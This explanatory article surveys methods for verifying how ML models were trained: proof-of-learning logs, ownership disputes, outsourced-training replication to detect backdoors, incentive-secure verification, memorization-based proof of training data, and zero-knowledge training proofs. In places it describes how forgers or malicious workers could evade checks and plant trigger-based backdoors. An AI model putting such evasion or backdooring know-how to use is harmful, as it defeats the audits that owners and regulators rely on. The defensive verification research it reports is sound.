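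As designed, that system saves storage in a way that weakens its security. After each epoch, the scientist learns which segments to keep and deletes the others. But once the scientist has learned all ten draws, they know that no more checks will follow and can fabricate the rest of the run. The formula holds only if the draws stay secret until the scientist has committed to the whole run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the scientist can't infer anything about later draws from earlier ones.

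Random checks work better against someone who skips a large part of the training than against a thief, who may need only one false step. In a run of 78,000 steps, checking ten random segments of 50 steps would catch a single false segment less than 1% of the time. The largest-updates rule is good at finding a single big jump. If the thief spreads the jump over many segments, random checks become more likely to hit a false one. A verifier in an ownership dispute would therefore benefit from using both, with a scaled tolerance.

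*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies random checks to larger models, including the language model Qwen3. It compares gradients instead of weights, and uses honest re-runs on different GPUs to set limits on how far the gradients may differ. None of the attacks tested succeeded, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints and an attacker who knew the limits, whereas the original proof-of-learning check failed in at least one setting. The system adds 14.3% to the computation, not counting the work of setting the limits. It covers only deviations that show up in the gradients, and does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored averages.

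Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, prove an upper bound on the chance that a given number of invalid updates will pass. In their system, a program that runs alongside the training records a fingerprint of every update in a signed chain and repeats randomly chosen updates exactly. For a language model with 2 billion weights, training took up to 1.19 times as long. The proof requires a trusted component that the trainer can't imitate or alter. In the practical version, this component is deliberately obscured software on the trainer's own machine, so its security depends on an engineering assumption. The bound applies only to invalid updates, so it doesn't rule out reaching stolen weights through valid updates with little computation.

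## What a log can settle: ownership, distributed training and audits

### An ownership dispute

Suppose a company called Alder trains a model and releases its weights, and a year later another company, Birch, presents the same weights as its own work. Under the procedure that Jia and colleagues describe, Alder prepares for such a dispute when training ends by encrypting the log with the court's public key, so that only the court's private key can open it. Alder then signs the encrypted log with its own private key and publishes it with a timestamp, for example in a public ledger. This commitment fixes the log's contents on a certain date without revealing them. The encryption stops Birch from copying the contents, and the timestamp stops it from republishing the encrypted file and claiming to have been first.

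When the dispute begins, the court checks Alder's signature, decrypts the log and verifies it in the usual way. Alder has to hand over private data only now, and only for the steps the court re-runs. If Alder's log passes and Birch has none, Alder wins.

The ruling is harder if Birch has forged a log that also passes verification, which researchers showed in 2022 to be possible. If better checks don't expose the forgery, the court must rely on the timestamps, and Alder's is earlier only if it published its commitment before Birch got the weights. A careful owner would therefore publish the commitment before releasing the model. Even then, an employee who steals the weights on the last day of training might publish a forged log first.

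### Models built on other models

Most developers start from weights that someone has already trained. But if the court accepted any starting point, Birch could train the stolen model for a few more steps, log them honestly, and claim the result. Proof-of-Learning therefore requires a chain of trust, in which a log that starts from trained weights must come with an earlier published log for those weights, and so on back to a random start. Birch has no such log for Alder's model, so its claim fails.

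An honest chain passes only if every log in it passes, so the probabilities multiply. If Alder fine-tuned a model that was a fine-tuned version of a third, and each of the three logs has an 82% chance of passing, the chain has only a 55% chance. The verifier can reduce the problem by recording which logs it has accepted, so that it can look them up instead of checking them again. But if the original developer never published a log, nobody who builds on that model can complete the chain.

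Birch could also imitate the model without having its weights. In model extraction, Birch would send the model many inputs, record the answers, and train a new model, called a surrogate, on them. Because Birch would have done that training itself, it could log it honestly. Jia and colleagues concede that a log neither prevents extraction nor links a surrogate to its source. A log protects Alder only if Birch claims Alder's original model as its own.

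Watermarks and dataset inference are better suited to providing evidence that one model derives from another. Dataset inference tests whether the suspect model behaves differently on the owner's training data than on other data, and it requires no change to the training. A log is evidence of who computed a particular set of weights, so an owner might need both kinds of evidence.

### Training on other people's machines

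In distributed training, the model's owner is the verifier and supplies the data, the starting weights and the checkpointing interval. So nobody has to test whether the starting weights are random, trace them through earlier logs, or disclose private data to a court, as they might in an ownership dispute. The owner can also check results as they arrive instead of years later on different hardware.

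But the owner still has to re-run training steps, and it probably hired the workers because it lacked the computing power. Some workers may also want to do harm rather than save effort. They could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger such as a small white square in the corner of a picture.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) proposes having other cloud providers re-run parts of the training. The client divides the training into sub-runs of k steps. A main provider does all of them and returns the weights after each one. The client also sends m randomly chosen sub-runs to the other n − 1 providers and measures the distance between every pair of resulting models. Honest providers get similar models, so the distances between them form a tight cluster. If the distances between the main provider's models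 and the others don't fit that cluster, the client concludes that the main provider tampered with the training.

The distance measures how differently two models behave rather than how much their weights differ, because an attacker can keep a backdoored model's weights close to those of a clean one. In the main test, eight of sixteen simulated providers each planted a different backdoor, and the method identified 99.6% of the malicious providers. It also worked with only three providers.

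If an attacker needs to corrupt just one of the T steps in a run, repeating m sub-runs of k steps each across n providers detects the attack with probability mk/T, and the client pays for mk(n − 1) extra steps. With 45 sub-runs and three providers, repeating nine sub-runs catches the attacker 20% of the time and adds 40% to the training cost. Repeating all 45 makes detection almost certain but triples the cost. These are worst cases, since later training can erase a backdoor that the attacker doesn't reinforce. However, the method assumes that the malicious providers don't collude. If they all planted the same backdoor, their models could form a cluster of their own.

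A worker who only wants to be paid is easier to deter. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) design a scheme in which cheating doesn't pay, for a blockchain where training replaces Bitcoin's hash puzzles. The protocol sets the random seed, so the worker can't choose the batches. The worker publishes a hash of the weights after each stage of training, and the verifier picks random stages to re-run only after that. Zhao and colleagues expect the results to match exactly, or within a very small tolerance if the machines differ.

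Suppose the training costs 80, the reward is 100, and the verifier checks one random stage. An honest worker earns 20. A worker that skips a tenth of the stages saves 8 but has a one in ten chance of losing the reward, so it earns 18 on average. If several workers race for the reward, skipping stages also improves a worker's chance of finishing first. The verifier must then check more stages or take a deposit that workers lose if they are caught cheating. Even without a deposit, the number of checks only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of epochs, so the verifier can check a smaller share of a longer run. The 2021 scheme checks every epoch, so the share stays the same however long the run is.

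This reasoning doesn't cover a worker who profits from the damage itself, such as one paid by a third party to insert a backdoor. Jia and colleagues also assumed an honest verifier. Without that assumption, if no worker cheats, a verifier who is paid per check earns most by approving everything without looking, which makes cheating profitable again. Zhao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make honesty by both sides a stable outcome if checking is costly and the verifier reports only "success" or "fail". They solve this by planting harmless deviations in the logs and paying verifiers to find them.

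### Which data produced the model

A regulator may care less about who trained a model than about what data it was trained on. This calls for a stricter standard, because a developer with something to hide might forge a log even if that takes more computation than training, which a thief would have no reason to do. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore aim for a "proof of training data" that protects against any forger with feasible computing power.

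If a verifier can reproduce the weights from a log, the declared data could have produced them, but the developer may have used other data. In the one-weight model, the two declared examples have an average gradient of −3 and move the weight from 2 to 2.3. A single secret example with input 1 and correct output 3.5 also has a gradient of −3. A developer could train on the secret example and log the two declared ones, and the verifier's re-run would match exactly, so even the tightest tolerance would not catch the substitution. The same can happen over an entire training run, as with the paired datasets in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

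To swap data like this, a developer has to look at the current weights and then find examples with the right gradient. Choi and colleagues make that harder by deriving the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a number the developer can vary to run several experiments. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character of one example changes the whole order, so the developer must choose all the data before knowing what the weights will be when each example is used. This would not prevent the use of examples that push many different models in the same direction, but Choi and colleagues know of no way to make such examples.

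They also found a way to check every segment of a log without re-running it. For each example, they take the model's average loss on held-out data and subtract its loss on that example. The higher the result, the better the model has memorized the example. In GPT-2 and in Pythia language models with up to a billion weights, memorization was highest, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the example, and then faded. Checkpoints that a forger makes by blending two models lack these peaks. If a forger joins two separate runs, the later checkpoints show no memorization of the earlier data.

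The same effect reveals skipped data. Suppose that during a segment, memorization rises by less than some threshold for 10% of held-out examples, but for only 4% of the examples the developer claims to have used. If the developer had skipped all the claimed examples, about 10% of them should fall below the threshold, so the developer can have skipped at most about 40%. In tests on GPT-2, this estimate distinguished complete segments from those in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

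Running these new tests on 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% of the computation used in training, excluding any re-running of suspicious segments, which is still the only way to confirm most violations. The verifier also has to re-run segments to find undeclared data, since it can't test for memorization of examples it doesn't have. Re-running exposed a segment with 5% added computer code, but a developer who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would probably escape detection. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance because the model generates much of it during training.

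Audits of training could support agreements between countries as well as domestic regulation, since states that build military AI may not trust each other's claims. If a government re-ran every training run in full, it would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits. Re-running only parts of the training takes less computing power, but the verifier still needs the data, weights, code and suitable hardware. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer disclose only hashes, and bring the data and weights to a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. A verifier with little hardware could ask the developer to repeat a segment and save more checkpoints, then choose a shorter segment within it, and continue until the segment is short enough for the verifier to re-run.

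### Evidence made during training

*Training Witnesses*, the system in which a program records a signed fingerprint of every update, addresses undeclared data more directly. Liu and Sharma argue that memorization tests can't rule out such data, because a model can memorize all the declared data and still have trained on more. Their program records a hash of each batch as the model trains on it. A verifier with only the certificate and the final weights can check whether a particular test question was in the training data. A verifier who also has the training data can check the developer's whole account of it.

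In their experiments, the system repeated 1% of updates and almost always caught data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts known to poison a model. For a model with 2 billion weights, it increased memory use by up to 11%, and a single processor core could check the certificate. A secret batch with exactly the same gradient as the declared one would still pass, but the developer would have to find it during training.

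Unlike Liu and Sharma's system, zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on obscured software on the developer's machine. They let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The developer first commits to both, then writes the training step as a large set of equations, most of which are long sums from matrix multiplications. The verifier checks each sum by sending random challenges instead of adding up the terms. Each answer halves the problem, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A developer who has cheated anywhere will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. For functions that are hard to express as sums, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed beforehand.

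*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also proves that every batch came from a dataset the developer committed to, and combines the proofs for all steps into one. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that the finished model reaches a stated loss on public test text, without proving the training steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the overheads that the developers of these systems reported, shown here beside those of *Training Witnesses*.

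| System | What it covers | Weights in the model | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | Pretraining | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time |
| Liao and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per step |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Loss of the finished model | 1.1–13 billion | 41–131 seconds per test |

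Xia and colleagues warn that the figures for zero-knowledge proofs come from different hardware and security levels, so the rows are not directly comparable. The gap between the first two rows is still very large. In Liao and colleagues' system, proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, so a 1,000-step fine-tuning run that takes a few minutes would need 34 to 69 hours of proving. One reason is that the proof must account for every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion weights, a single step uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one GPU only because the system handles one layer at a time.

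Akgül and colleagues report that the verifier, by contrast, can check the proof of a whole run in less than 200 milliseconds. Their system also requires the developer to train with simplified arithmetic, which made the model 2–3% worse by perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. The 2021 log does not require this change.

A proof of fine-tuning also starts from an existing model and covers nothing earlier, so a regulator who wants to know about all the data would need a chain of trust here too. *zkLLMPoT* avoids proving each step, but anyone who has the weights can run the model on the test text and prove the result, so Birch could do that with Alder's model as easily as Alder could.
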